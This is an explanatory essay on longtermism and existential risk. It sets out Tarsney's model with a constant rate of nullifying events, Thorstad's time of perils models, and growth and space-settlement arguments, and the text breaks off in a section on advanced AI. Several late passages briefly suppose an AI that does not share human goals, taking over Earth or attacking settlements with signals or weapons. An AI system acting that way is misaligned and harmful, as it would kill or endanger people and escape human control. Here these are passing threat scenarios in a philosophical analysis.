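# The time of perils and Tarsney's constant rate of nullifying events

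## What does Tarsney's model say, and why does it hold the rate of nullifying events constant?

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, but the models in this debate treat it as the risk of extinction. Preventing a catastrophe today does much more good if the hypothesis is true, because a civilization that survives the dangerous period may then last for millions of years. If the risk stays high, a later disaster will probably destroy that civilization anyway, so preventing the earlier one gains much less time.

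The question matters most for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. Humanity could survive on Earth for some 500 million years, until the Sun's growing output makes the planet too hot for complex life, and for far longer if people settle other star systems. Longtermists commonly weigh such prospects by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives then counts for as much as saving ten lives for certain. Since extinction would rule out all the lives that might otherwise follow, even a minute cut in its probability can have a higher expected value than anything the same money could do for people alive now.

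But the far future is also very hard to predict. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023), Christian Tarsney asks whether that difficulty defeats the argument from size. He grants longtermists their ethical view that total welfare is what matters, and their decision theory, which says the right choice is the one with the highest expected value. On questions of fact, he mostly picks numbers unfavorable to longtermism, to test whether it still holds up.

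### The choice and the nullifying events

Tarsney compares two ways a philanthropic organization could spend $1 million. It could fund public health in the developing world, or it could fund work to reduce existential risk, such as research on pandemics from new pathogens. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so $1 million would save about 333 lives. Tarsney counts 30 healthy years for each life, which makes the public health grant worth about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of healthy life). He uses this total as his unit of value, so the grant to reduce existential risk is better if its expected value is greater than 1.

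The longtermist grant does good by raising the probability that civilization still exists at the start of the far future, which Tarsney places 1,000 years from now. The benefit then lasts until some event makes it irrelevant whether the grant succeeded. Tarsney calls this an "exogenous nullifying event", or nullifying event for short.

A negative nullifying event is a later catastrophe that destroys the civilization that was saved. For example, humanity might survive the next thousand years, thanks in part to the grant, and then fight a war a century later that kills everyone. A positive nullifying event is the rise of another civilization that would have replaced a lost one. For example, if humanity died out because nobody made the grant, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth a million years later. This possibility counts against the grant because the grant's value lies in the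 difference between a world with civilization and a world without one, and that difference ends once a replacement would have arrived.

"Exogenous" means only that the chance of these events does not depend on which grant the organization makes. A civilization can still cause a nullifying event itself, as with the war.

### The formula

Tarsney puts the expected value of the longtermist grant, L, as follows:

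EV(L) = p × ∫ (value at time t) × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up value from t = 0, set at 1,000 years from the present, until the universe can no longer support life (or until the Solar System no longer can, if humanity never leaves it).

The first factor, p, is the amount by which the grant raises the probability that civilization exists at t = 0. The value at time t is how much better it is, in that year, for civilization to exist than not to exist. Tarsney models this value in two ways. In the steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces the same value every year. In the cubic growth model, humanity spreads to other stars at a constant speed in all directions. The settled region is then a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of time, and the number of inhabited stars grows roughly in proportion to that volume.

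The last factor, e^(−rt), is the probability that no nullifying event has occurred by time t, where r is the rate of such events per year. At a rate of one in ten thousand per year, the probability is about 37% after 10,000 years and less than one in 20,000 after 100,000 years.

A constant r has the same effect as a discount rate in economics, which shrinks the weight of each later year by a fixed proportion. Later years count for less because the state of the world is less likely to still depend on the grant by then, not because of impatience.

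Any constant rate of nullifying events, however small, eventually outweighs cubic growth. A quantity that grows with the cube of time t increases by a fraction of about 3/t per year, which shrinks as t grows. The discount removes the same fraction, r, every year. The two fractions are equal at t = 3/r, and after that each year contributes less than the one before. If r is one in 100,000 per year, the yearly contribution peaks after 300,000 years, and 99% of the grant's value has arrived after about a million years. The total is therefore finite even if the universe stays habitable forever. How much value builds up before the discount outweighs the growth depends on the numbers in the model.

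### The numbers and the results

Tarsney estimates p by imagining that all of humanity did nothing for a thousand years except try to survive. He assumes, as a safe lower bound, that this would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year would work about 10^16 hours over the millennium. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. If every hour contributes equally, spending the million dollars raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of one percentage point, so p = 2×10^−14.

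He considers this figure far too low, because the first efforts on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the average effort. He also compares it with published estimates. Work by Millett and Snyder-Beattie on biosecurity implies a p between 6.4×10^−14 and 8×10^−10, and Todd's estimate for extinction risk in general implies 10^−7. He keeps the low figure to make the test hard.

The other inputs are mostly cautious too. Earth keeps producing 6 billion healthy life years annually, about what it produces today. In the cubic growth model, settlement starts at t = 0 and moves at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people living roughly as well as happy people do now. Tarsney concedes that the speed is less cautious than the rest. Delaying the start by 500 years barely changes the result.

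Tarsney gives no single estimate of r. He thinks it is below 1% per year, since even the most pessimistic academic forecast he found, a 50% chance that humanity does not survive the century, comes to about 0.7% per year. He also sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that they would not matter even over the whole life of the stars. So he computes the grant's value for a range of rates. The table gives his results in units of 10,000 healthy life years, with the yearly rates also converted into a chance per century.

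| Rate r per year | Chance of a nullifying event per century | Cubic growth model | Steady state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 63% | 1.23×10^−6 | 1.2×10^−6 |
| 10^−3 | 9.5% | 3.44×10^−4 | 1.2×10^−5 |
| 10^−4 | 1% | 3.32 | 1.2×10^−4 |
| 10^−5 | 0.1% | 3.32×10^4 | 1.2×10^−3 |
| 10^−6 | 0.01% | 4.74×10^7 | 0.012 |
| 10^−8 | 0.0001% | 4.49×10^11 | 1.19 |

In the cubic growth model, the longtermist grant beats public health if r is below about 1.35×10^−4 per year, or 1.3% per century. Tarsney places this threshold toward the high end of plausible long-run rates, though he does not think the true rate is obviously lower. In the steady state model, the threshold is about 1.2×10^−8 per year, roughly one in a million per century, which he calls extremely demanding for a civilization confined to one planet.

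The cubic model's results are so sensitive to r because a lower rate lets the civilization both last longer and reach more stars. Over much of the range, cutting r to a tenth multiplies the grant's value by about 10,000. Between r = 10^−3 and r = 10^−6, the value rises by a factor of more than 100 billion. In the steady state model, cutting r to a tenth multiplies the value by at most ten, and the gains stop once r is so low that the end of the habitable Solar System sets the limit. Even with no nullifying events, the grant would be worth only 6 units.

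That ceiling is low largely because p is tiny. If $1 million lowered extinction risk by one in ten billion, and a future civilization on Earth or nearby produced a hundred times as much value as today's, the steady state threshold would rise to about 0.006 per year. Tarsney finds it entirely realistic that r would stay below that. He then replaces his single estimates with ranges of possible values, which strengthens the case for the longtermist grant but makes its advantage depend on very small probabilities.

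The time of perils hypothesis concerns only part of r. It predicts a fall in existential risk, the source of negative nullifying events, but doesn't cover how soon another civilization would replace a lost one. Tarsney thinks such replacements occur at a rate of no more than 10^−6 per year, so if r is much higher than that, catastrophes account for most of it, and a fall in existential risk would lower r too. But r can't fall below the rate of replacements. In the steady state model, that rate alone may be too high, since he finds it plausible that the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth exceeds the threshold of 1.2×10^−8. If it does, then on his low value of p the longtermist grant would not win even if existential risk fell to zero after the perilous period.

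### Why the rate is constant

Tarsney deliberately holds r, the rate of nullifying events, constant, even though much depends on it. He mentions the time of perils hypothesis, on which r would eventually fall, calls it plausible but highly speculative, and gives several reasons for leaving it out.

Tarsney holds r, the rate of nullifying events, constant partly for simplicity. In a 2019 talk, also called *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, he said that we have no information about the world beyond the next thousand years that would give us reason to think nullifying events are more likely in one period than in another. Any estimate of how r changes over that time would have to be a guess.

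Tarsney also holds the rate constant because he chooses assumptions that are unfavourable to longtermism, within reason. A falling rate would favour the longtermist grant, so leaving it out makes the test harder to pass. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*, he described the constant rate as an "ineliminable" minimum chance of extinction per century. He meant it as the worst case a reasonable person might believe in, and he allowed that the chance of a nullifying event might well decline over time.

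His third reason is that even if we had good grounds to expect each present danger to subside, that would be weak evidence that the total risk will fall, because growing capabilities may bring new dangers. Most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago and arose as unforeseen consequences of new technology and industry. The apparent rise in risk over the past century even gives some reason to expect that new dangers will be worse. This argument casts doubt on the time of perils hypothesis itself, and the philosopher David Thorstad, whose own models come next, has developed the case against it much further.

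The last reason is that t starts a thousand years from now. Tarsney writes that even if we live in a time of perils, it is plausible that the period will have largely ended by then and that risk will be roughly constant afterward. In his *Summary* of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Elliott Thornley says explicitly that the constant rate is therefore compatible with the time of perils hypothesis.

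So Tarsney had anticipated the reply that risk will fall. Someone who expects extinction risk to be 20% this century and one in a million per year by the fourth millennium can use his formula as it stands, with r = 10^−6. For that person, the hypothesis is a reason to choose a low r. The formula would need to change only if risk were still falling substantially more than a thousand years from now, for instance because settling the stars takes that long and reduces the risk. Tarsney lists a time-varying rate among the improvements he leaves to future work.

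Tarsney's reasons for holding the rate r constant support different values of r. The rate ought to be high if it represents the worst case, but it may be very low if it represents the risk that remains after a perilous period ends. A constant rate suits both readings, but only the first makes the model a hard test of longtermism. Tarsney leaves the choice of r, and therefore the choice between these readings, to the reader.

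### The first thousand years

In a critique of the working paper, written for a programme in which teams look for flaws in influential arguments, Anjay Friedman, Bryce Woodworth and Chris Lonsberry (2022) object that the model starts considering persistence only after 1,000 years. Someone who doubts that our actions have lasting effects will already have those doubts about the next century, and will not accept a calculation that considers nullifying events only after the effect has survived a millennium.

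They put the case in a dialogue between Larry, a longtermist, and Sandy, a sceptic. Sandy accepts that humanity must survive the next ten years in order to be here in a thousand, but she distrusts how Larry arrives at p. She argues that a humanity that coordinated perfectly on its own survival would already be a utopia, so it is a poor guide to what a grant can do in the real world. People working in year 500 of the project would have to look only 500 years ahead, so their task would be easier than ours. A grant could also do harm, for example if it funded research on a pathogen that then escaped.

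Tarsney's definition of p answers the main complaint. He defines p as the change in the probability that civilization exists a thousand years from now, at t = 0, so he does not assume that a success in this decade lasts until then. If a grant prevents a catastrophe in 2040 but another catastrophe kills everyone in 2500, the grant has made no difference to whether civilization exists at t = 0. Therefore p must account for all the risk before t = 0, including the whole of a perilous period that ends within the millennium. Friedman and colleagues anticipate this answer and reply that adjusting p to meet their concern adds complexity that is hard to justify. They would prefer a model without the waiting time, in which r alone represents how long effects last.

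Their objection is stronger against Tarsney's number than against the structure of his model. He bases 2×10^−14 on a guess about the whole thousand years rather than working through the risk century by century. When he compares it with other researchers' higher estimates, which cover shorter periods, he acknowledges that he is ignoring the chance that humanity escapes a catastrophe this century but dies out before the millennium ends. Those comparisons therefore give less support for a higher p than they seem to.

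As a rough calculation, suppose that extinction risk stays at 20% per century. A grant that prevents extinction this century then makes a difference at t = 0 only if humanity also survives the following nine centuries, which has a probability of 0.8^9, or about 13%. If Tarsney had overlooked this entirely, and p had to shrink to 13% of his figure, the threshold in the cubic growth model would fall only from 1.35×10^−4 to about 8×10^−5 per year, because value in that model depends steeply on r. In the steady state model, the same change would reduce the grant's greatest possible value from 6 units to 0.8, and public health would be the better choice at every rate.

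## How much does a falling rate raise the value of reducing existential risk?

The rate of nullifying events in Tarsney's formula can be low or high, but it can't start high and later drop. Thorstad models such a drop century by century in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which he later published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* as *High risk, low reward*. His models extend earlier work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he did not write them as a reply to Tarsney.

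Thorstad challenges two beliefs that many longtermists hold together. Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high, for example 20%. Ord puts the risk at one in six by 2100. The astronomical value thesis says that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical expected value. Thorstad argues that pessimism undermines the thesis unless risk is going to fall. This is surprising because people usually have more reason to act against a likely disaster than an unlikely one.

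### If risk never falls

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, q. (He writes r for this risk, but here r is Tarsney's yearly rate.) The expected value of the future is then v(1−q)/q. The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from q to (1−f)q, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fq. If humanity does survive it, the expected value of this century and everything after it is v/q. Multiplying the two gives the value of the intervention:

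fq × v/q = fv

The risk q cancels out because a higher risk makes the same fractional cut more likely to save the world, but also shortens the time the saved world is expected to last. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half the value of a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century.

Pessimism about existential risk gives less support to reducing it if the intervention removes a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%, because the future it protects is a hundred times longer.

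Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow, which makes the intervention worth more but also means that a higher assumed risk reduces its value by more. *High risk, low reward* shows in an appendix that, with cubic growth, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 60v if the risk is 20% per century and about 75 million v if it is 0.2%. Longer-lasting interventions don't add enough value to support the thesis either. If value is constant and risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut in every century's risk forever is worth only five-ninths of v.

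### If risk falls after a perilous period

In Thorstad's time of perils model, risk is q per century for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, q_L. An intervention that cuts this century's risk by the fraction f is worth

fv[1−(1−q)^N] + fq(1−q)^(N−1) × V_SAFE

where V_SAFE = v(1−q_L)/q_L is the expected value of the future for a civilization that has reached safety.

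The part before the plus sign is the extra value that the intervention produces during the perilous period. It is always less than fv, so it can never be large. The part after the plus sign is the extra value from the safe period, which is V_SAFE times the increase in the chance of reaching that period.

The intervention has astronomical value only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Each additional perilous century multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 1−q, so a long period makes that chance tiny. V_SAFE is only about v/q_L, so a safe period with a 1% risk per century is worth 99 centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the perilous risk is 20% per century.

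| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

With no fall at all, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. A drop to 0.1% after two centuries therefore makes it 160 times more valuable, but if the drop takes ten centuries, the gain is only 28-fold. (The penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries in its text for the two-century case, but the table and the formula both give 16.)

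Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### How the two models fit together

The intervention raises the chance of reaching safety by fq(1−q)^(N−1). This is Tarsney's p if time in his model starts when the perils end. V_SAFE then corresponds to the integral in his steady state model, where value is also constant. Thorstad's model therefore provides a way to calculate p from the risk in each century before that start, which Tarsney's model lacks.

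For example, suppose the risk is 20% per century for ten centuries, which is how long Tarsney waits before applying his constant rate of nullifying events. Then p is about 0.027 × f. Tarsney's low estimate of p, 2×10^−14, would mean that $1 million cuts this century's risk by less than a trillionth of its current level.

Combining the models also shows when a higher estimate of risk strengthens the case for reducing it. A higher q makes a given fractional cut larger in absolute terms, but it lowers the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period. For a fixed f, p is highest at q = 1/N. If the perils last two centuries, p keeps rising until the risk reaches 50% per century, so someone who believes the risk is 20% has more reason to act than someone who believes it is 5%. If they last ten centuries, p peaks at a risk of 10% per century. At that level, cutting this century's risk by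 a tenth raises the chance of reaching safety by 0.39 percentage points. The same fractional cut raises it by 0.27 points at a risk of 20%, and by only 0.01 points at 50%.

### A falling rate in Tarsney's model

Neither Tarsney nor Thorstad puts a falling rate into the cubic growth model, but Tarsney's formula is easy to extend. The figures below are new calculations from his inputs. Suppose that r, the rate of nullifying events, is 10^−3 per year for the first 1,000 years in his model and then drops permanently to a lower level. The grant's effect has a 37% chance of lasting through those 1,000 years, so the grant keeps about 37% of the value it would have had if the lower rate had applied from the start. Values are in Tarsney's units of 10,000 healthy life years, with p fixed at 2×10^−14.

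| Rate per year after the first 1,000 years | Cubic growth model | Steady state model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 (no fall) | 3.4×10^−4 | 1.2×10^−5 |
| 10^−4 | 1.35 | 5.2×10^−5 |
| 10^−5 | 1.2×10^4 | 4.5×10^−4 |
| 10^−6 | 1.7×10^7 | 0.0044 |
| 10^−8 | 1.7×10^11 | 0.44 |

A fall in the rate to 10^−6 makes the grant about 50 billion times more valuable in the cubic growth model. Public health, which is worth 1 unit, goes from far better than the grant to far worse. In the steady state model, the same fall makes the grant only about 370 times more valuable, and public health is still far better. The increases differ so much because a longer future also means more stars only in the cubic growth model.

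The grant also loses its advantage if the rate falls too late. Each additional 1,000 years at a rate of 10^−3 per year cuts the grant's value to 37% of what it was. In the cubic growth model, if the rate eventually drops to 10^−6, the grant loses its advantage once the rate has stayed at 10^−3 for about 17,700 years. If the rate starts at 10^−2 instead, the grant loses its advantage after only about 1,770 years.

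These limits favor the grant because they hold p fixed. A rate of 10^−2 per year would probably not begin just when Tarsney's clock starts. If existential risk were that high throughout the preceding thousand years, humanity would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving to the start of the clock, and p would be much smaller for any given cut in this century's risk.

### How far risk has to fall

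The rate has to fall much less for the grant to beat public health than for it to have astronomical value. In the cubic growth model, an initial 1,000 years at 10^−3 per year lowers the threshold for beating public health only slightly, from about 1.3% per century to 1.1%. If someone puts existential risk at 20% per century today, it would therefore have to fall to about a twentieth of that level for the grant to beat public health. But at 1% per century, the grant is worth only about three times as much as public health, even without the dangerous first millennium. For it to be worth tens of millions of times as much, the rate has to fall to about 0.01% per century, which is one two-thousandth of the 20% level.

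An intervention can also beat public health without having astronomical value in Thorstad's sense. In his constant-risk model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v, where v is the value of a century. If v is what Tarsney assumes for Earth today, the cut is worth 60 billion healthy life years. Buying that many through public health grants would cost $6 trillion at Tarsney's rate of 10,000 per million dollars. So even if risk never falls, a 10% cut that cost $1 trillion would do more good per dollar than public health. *High risk, low reward* allows that some efforts may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today. Thorstad's models give the value of a cut in risk but not its cost, so they can't show by themselves that public health is the better choice.

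Positive nullifying events also limit how much a falling rate raises the value of reducing existential risk, because they don't become rarer when existential risk falls. Thorstad leaves them out of his time of perils model, so the value in that model grows without limit as post-peril risk approaches zero. Adding them at Tarsney's maximum rate, 0.01% per century, would halve the largest value in Thorstad's table, from 160v to 80v. Cutting post-peril risk to zero would then bring it back only to 160v.

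### The choice of a post-peril floor

Estimates of how much a falling rate raises the value of reducing existential risk depend heavily on the level at which the modeller assumes the rate stops falling. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* (2023) summarizes a model that combines four paths for risk with five for value. Reducing risk has astronomical value in only some of the 20 combinations. The technical report behind that summary, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, measures time in years instead of centuries and lets the effect of an intervention last for different periods.

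One of the interventions lowers extinction risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. If every year has the same value, the intervention is worth about 18 times more with a time of perils than with constant risk. If the value of each year grows cubically, it is worth about 160,000 times more. A second perilous period later reduces these values by less than a fifth, because civilization would probably survive that period too.

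The gain is only 18-fold because Muñoz Morán assumes a fairly high risk after the time of perils. In his worked example, extinction risk is about 0.22% per year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% per year after that. The later rate is about 1% per century, the highest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table. If it were one in a million per year, the gain would be about 1,800-fold.

A permanent risk of 0.01% per year is also hard to believe over long periods. At that rate, a civilization that has survived the time of perils has a chance of about 4 in 10^44 of lasting another million years, so assuming it all but rules out a long future from the start. If a civilization did last that long, its survival would be strong evidence that the true risk was lower.

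This effect can be strong. Suppose the risk of extinction per century is constant but unknown, and every level from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset. The chance of extinction is then one half in the first century. It falls to one third in the second century and 1% in the 99th for a civilization that survives that long. The estimated risk falls even though the actual risk never changes, because survival makes the higher levels less likely. The starting assumption is unrealistic, but the example shows why a fixed floor can make the far future look more dangerous than the evidence would suggest by then.

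### Background risk and population

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that well-known estimates exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. Two of the mistakes he describes matter much less if risk will soon fall.

One mistake is to confuse risk in a single century with cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time over a long period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which makes it a larger change than it sounds. If risk is constant, even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century.

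If there is a time of perils, Bostrom's small change again requires only a small cut in this century's risk. If a risk of 20% per century lasted for two centuries and then practically vanished, an intervention could achieve that change by cutting this century's risk by about 0.000006% of its level.

The other mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the risk from all the dangers that an intervention leaves in place. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion on biosecurity reduced biological risk by 1%. With their highest estimates of biological risk, the cost is between $0.125 and $5. When Thorstad recalculates it with a total existential risk of 20% per century and an intervention that affects only this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs.

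Those higher costs depend on the risk staying at 20%. If it dropped to 0.1% after two centuries, the cost under Thorstad's time of perils formula would be roughly $1.60 to $6.20, and biosecurity would again be much cheaper than global health. He accepts that his points about cumulative and background risk are weaker if the time of perils hypothesis is true.

His third point, about population, still holds. Estimates of the future's value often assume that people will fill whatever space they can reach. Thorstad changes Tarsney's cubic growth model so that each new colony takes 1,000 years to mature before its people move on to the next star, about five light-years away. Settlement then advances at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%, and the grant beats public health only if risk is below 0.145% per century, instead of about 1.3%. A large fall in risk can still make up for this. In the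 earlier example, where risk falls to 10^−6 per year after 1,000 years, slower settlement would reduce the value from 17 million units to about 15,000, still far more than that of public health.

A shrinking population is a bigger problem, because a fall in extinction risk adds little if few people will be born anyway. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and stay there. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no extinction risk.

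## Is there good reason to expect risk to fall far enough and soon enough?

A fall in existential risk from 20% per century to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction, and it has to come within a few centuries if the risk stays at 20% until then. New technology may keep raising the risk instead, so Thorstad looks for a specific reason to expect a fall. In *High risk, low reward*, he considers arguments from greater wisdom, greater wealth and the settlement of space, and finds all three inconclusive.

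### Growing wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who often gets credit for the idea of a time of perils, thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord agrees, and compares humanity to a very young person who may yet acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. A wiser humanity would take existential risk more seriously and act to reduce it.

Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would cut risk so much. He uses unity as a test. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the benefit of preventing extinction, and a united humanity would count everyone. But a country with 5% of the world's people would then have only twenty times as many people to protect, so Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times more important to it. (Only India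 and China actually have that large a share. For them the factor is about six, and for the United States it is about 24.)

A twentyfold stronger incentive may well cut risk by less than a factor of twenty, since the cheapest safety measures are usually taken first. Even a twentyfold cut would only lower the risk from 20% to 1% per century, which is still 100 times too high for the longtermist grant to have astronomical value.

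Thorstad's limit covers only the number of people a government cares about. Unity could also remove some dangers directly, because countries under a common authority would have less reason to arm against one another or to rush out a risky technology before a rival does. This might cut risk by much more than a factor of twenty, but current trends give little reason to expect that much unity.

Thorstad has similar doubts about patience. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make politics somewhat less short-sighted, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

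### Growing wealth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), offers an economic argument that Thorstad considers one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis. One part of the economy produces consumer goods, C, and another produces safety, H. Existential risk depends on both:

risk = constant × C^a / H^b

The exponent a measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and b measures how strongly safety output lowers it. If a and b are equal, the risk falls whenever safety output grows faster than consumption.

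As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose if civilization ends. The best plan therefore moves more and more workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner shows that this shift can drive risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Risk falls this fast only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly as people get richer, and if growth in consumption doesn't raise risk much more strongly than growth in safety work lowers it. Otherwise, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

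Risk may rise for a long time before it falls, because a poorer society gains more from consumption and has less to protect. Economists call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from technology, not consumption. Engineered pandemics become more likely as biology advances, whether or not people buy more goods. He also doubts that spending can always reduce risk. Protecting Earth from large asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but Ord opposes developing one because people could also use it to send an asteroid towards Earth.

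His other main objection is that Aschenbrenner assumes society divides its resources in the best possible way. Real governments have strong reasons to spend too little on safety, since each country pays for its own efforts while most of the benefit goes to others. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, also expects governments and markets to underinvest.

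In a later version of the paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) change the source of the risk:

risk per year = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most society could consume, and x is the share of that maximum it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying to detect pandemics early. If x stays the same, better technology always raises the risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β is larger than α, so society can always lower the risk by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, a society that doubles its technology and halves x consumes as much as before at half the risk.

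Whether the best plan leads to lasting safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is above 1, the welfare gained from a 1% rise in consumption shrinks towards zero as people get richer, but the value of the civilization they could lose does not. It then makes sense to accept less and less risk, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or lower, risk falls too slowly or stops falling, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ.

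In their illustration, existential risk is 0.1% per year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Working through their formulas with the same numbers gives a peak risk of about 16% per century. The risk then takes roughly 650 years to fall to 1% per century and 1,800 years to fall to 0.01%.

This decline is much slower than the sudden drop in Thorstad's model, but the risk falls throughout. Cutting the next century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of permanent survival by about one percentage point, compared with 0.27 points in the earlier example of a thousand years at 20% risk per century.

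Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It does answer his point about consumption, since technology itself now raises the risk. But when they make β larger than α, they assume that money can always buy enough safety rather than showing it. The assumption would fail if some future technology let a few people kill everyone and no affordable defence existed.

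The new version only partly answers the objection about real spending. The planner in the model needn't care much about the distant future, so society needs far less patience than Thorstad's discussion of wisdom suggests. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge assuming optimal policy, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that technology can provide solutions directly, but the Kuznets curve still depends on a planner who becomes more willing to pay for safety.

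Competition could prevent that even in a rich world. Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, pointed out in a 2019 online discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much they consume. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar problem in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though success has negative expected value for them. More wealth could therefore raise the risk if it increases the prize for winning.

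### Settling space

A civilization on many planets could survive the loss of any one of them. Thorstad accepts that this would protect humanity from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Eliminating natural risk would therefore remove less than a thousandth of the total.

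The larger risks come from people. Thorstad doubts that a settlement on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth, and suspects that terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth could also get their pathogen to another planet. Settlements around distant stars might have years to prepare for an attack, but humanity probably won't establish any for thousands of years.

Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that humanity could still have a very long future even if only a few settlements survived. Distance would make war between planets difficult and often pointless. A computer virus or a hostile AI could travel as a signal, but someone would have to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and might cut off contact.

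A commenter on Rendall's post objects that an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could send weapons instead of signals, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Other planets are also much less habitable than Earth, so settlements there would be easier to destroy. Rendall answers that an attacker would need an unusual motive to hunt down isolated settlements, and that the defenders might see the attack coming. Another commenter worries that more settlements would mean more places where someone could build a weapon capable of destroying them all.

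How much settlement lowers the risk depends mainly on how many dangers the settlements share. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But if a single threat had a 1% chance of destroying all of them, the total risk could not fall below 1%. Rendall gives good reasons to think the settlements would share fewer dangers than Thorstad suggests, but less reason to think self-sufficient settlements will exist soon enough to keep the perilous period short.

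### Advanced AI

Thorstad sets AI aside because the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper. This leaves a large gap in his case against the time of perils hypothesis. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at about 10% from AI that doesn't share human goals, compared with about 3% from engineered pandemics. AI is also the most common suggestion for how the perilous period might end.

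Risk might fall if people build AI that is very capable and aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intend. Such systems could help detect new pathogens, prevent anyone from using the worst weapons and stop dangerous AI before it spreads. David Bernard examines this possibility in *Charting the precipice* (2023), a report for Rethink Priorities.

He quotes Shulman, who thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, partly because aligned AI would block hostile AI and many other threats. Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a robust state at more than 50%. Civilization's life expectancy is then very long even though its safety is far from certain. For example, a 50% chance of lasting a billion years gives an expected lifespan of at least 500 million years.

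There is also a general reason to expect civilizations that survive to become stable. A civilization can't stay in a very dangerous situation forever, because it eventually either dies out or becomes safer. If a lasting safe situation is possible, a civilization that reaches it can stay there, so the longer a civilization survives, the more likely it is to have reached one. But this doesn't show how many civilizations die out first, or whether a lasting safe situation is possible.

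Bernard lists 18 premises that the case for AI ending the perilous period may need. He does not regard all of them as strictly necessary. Five concern the fall in risk itself:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
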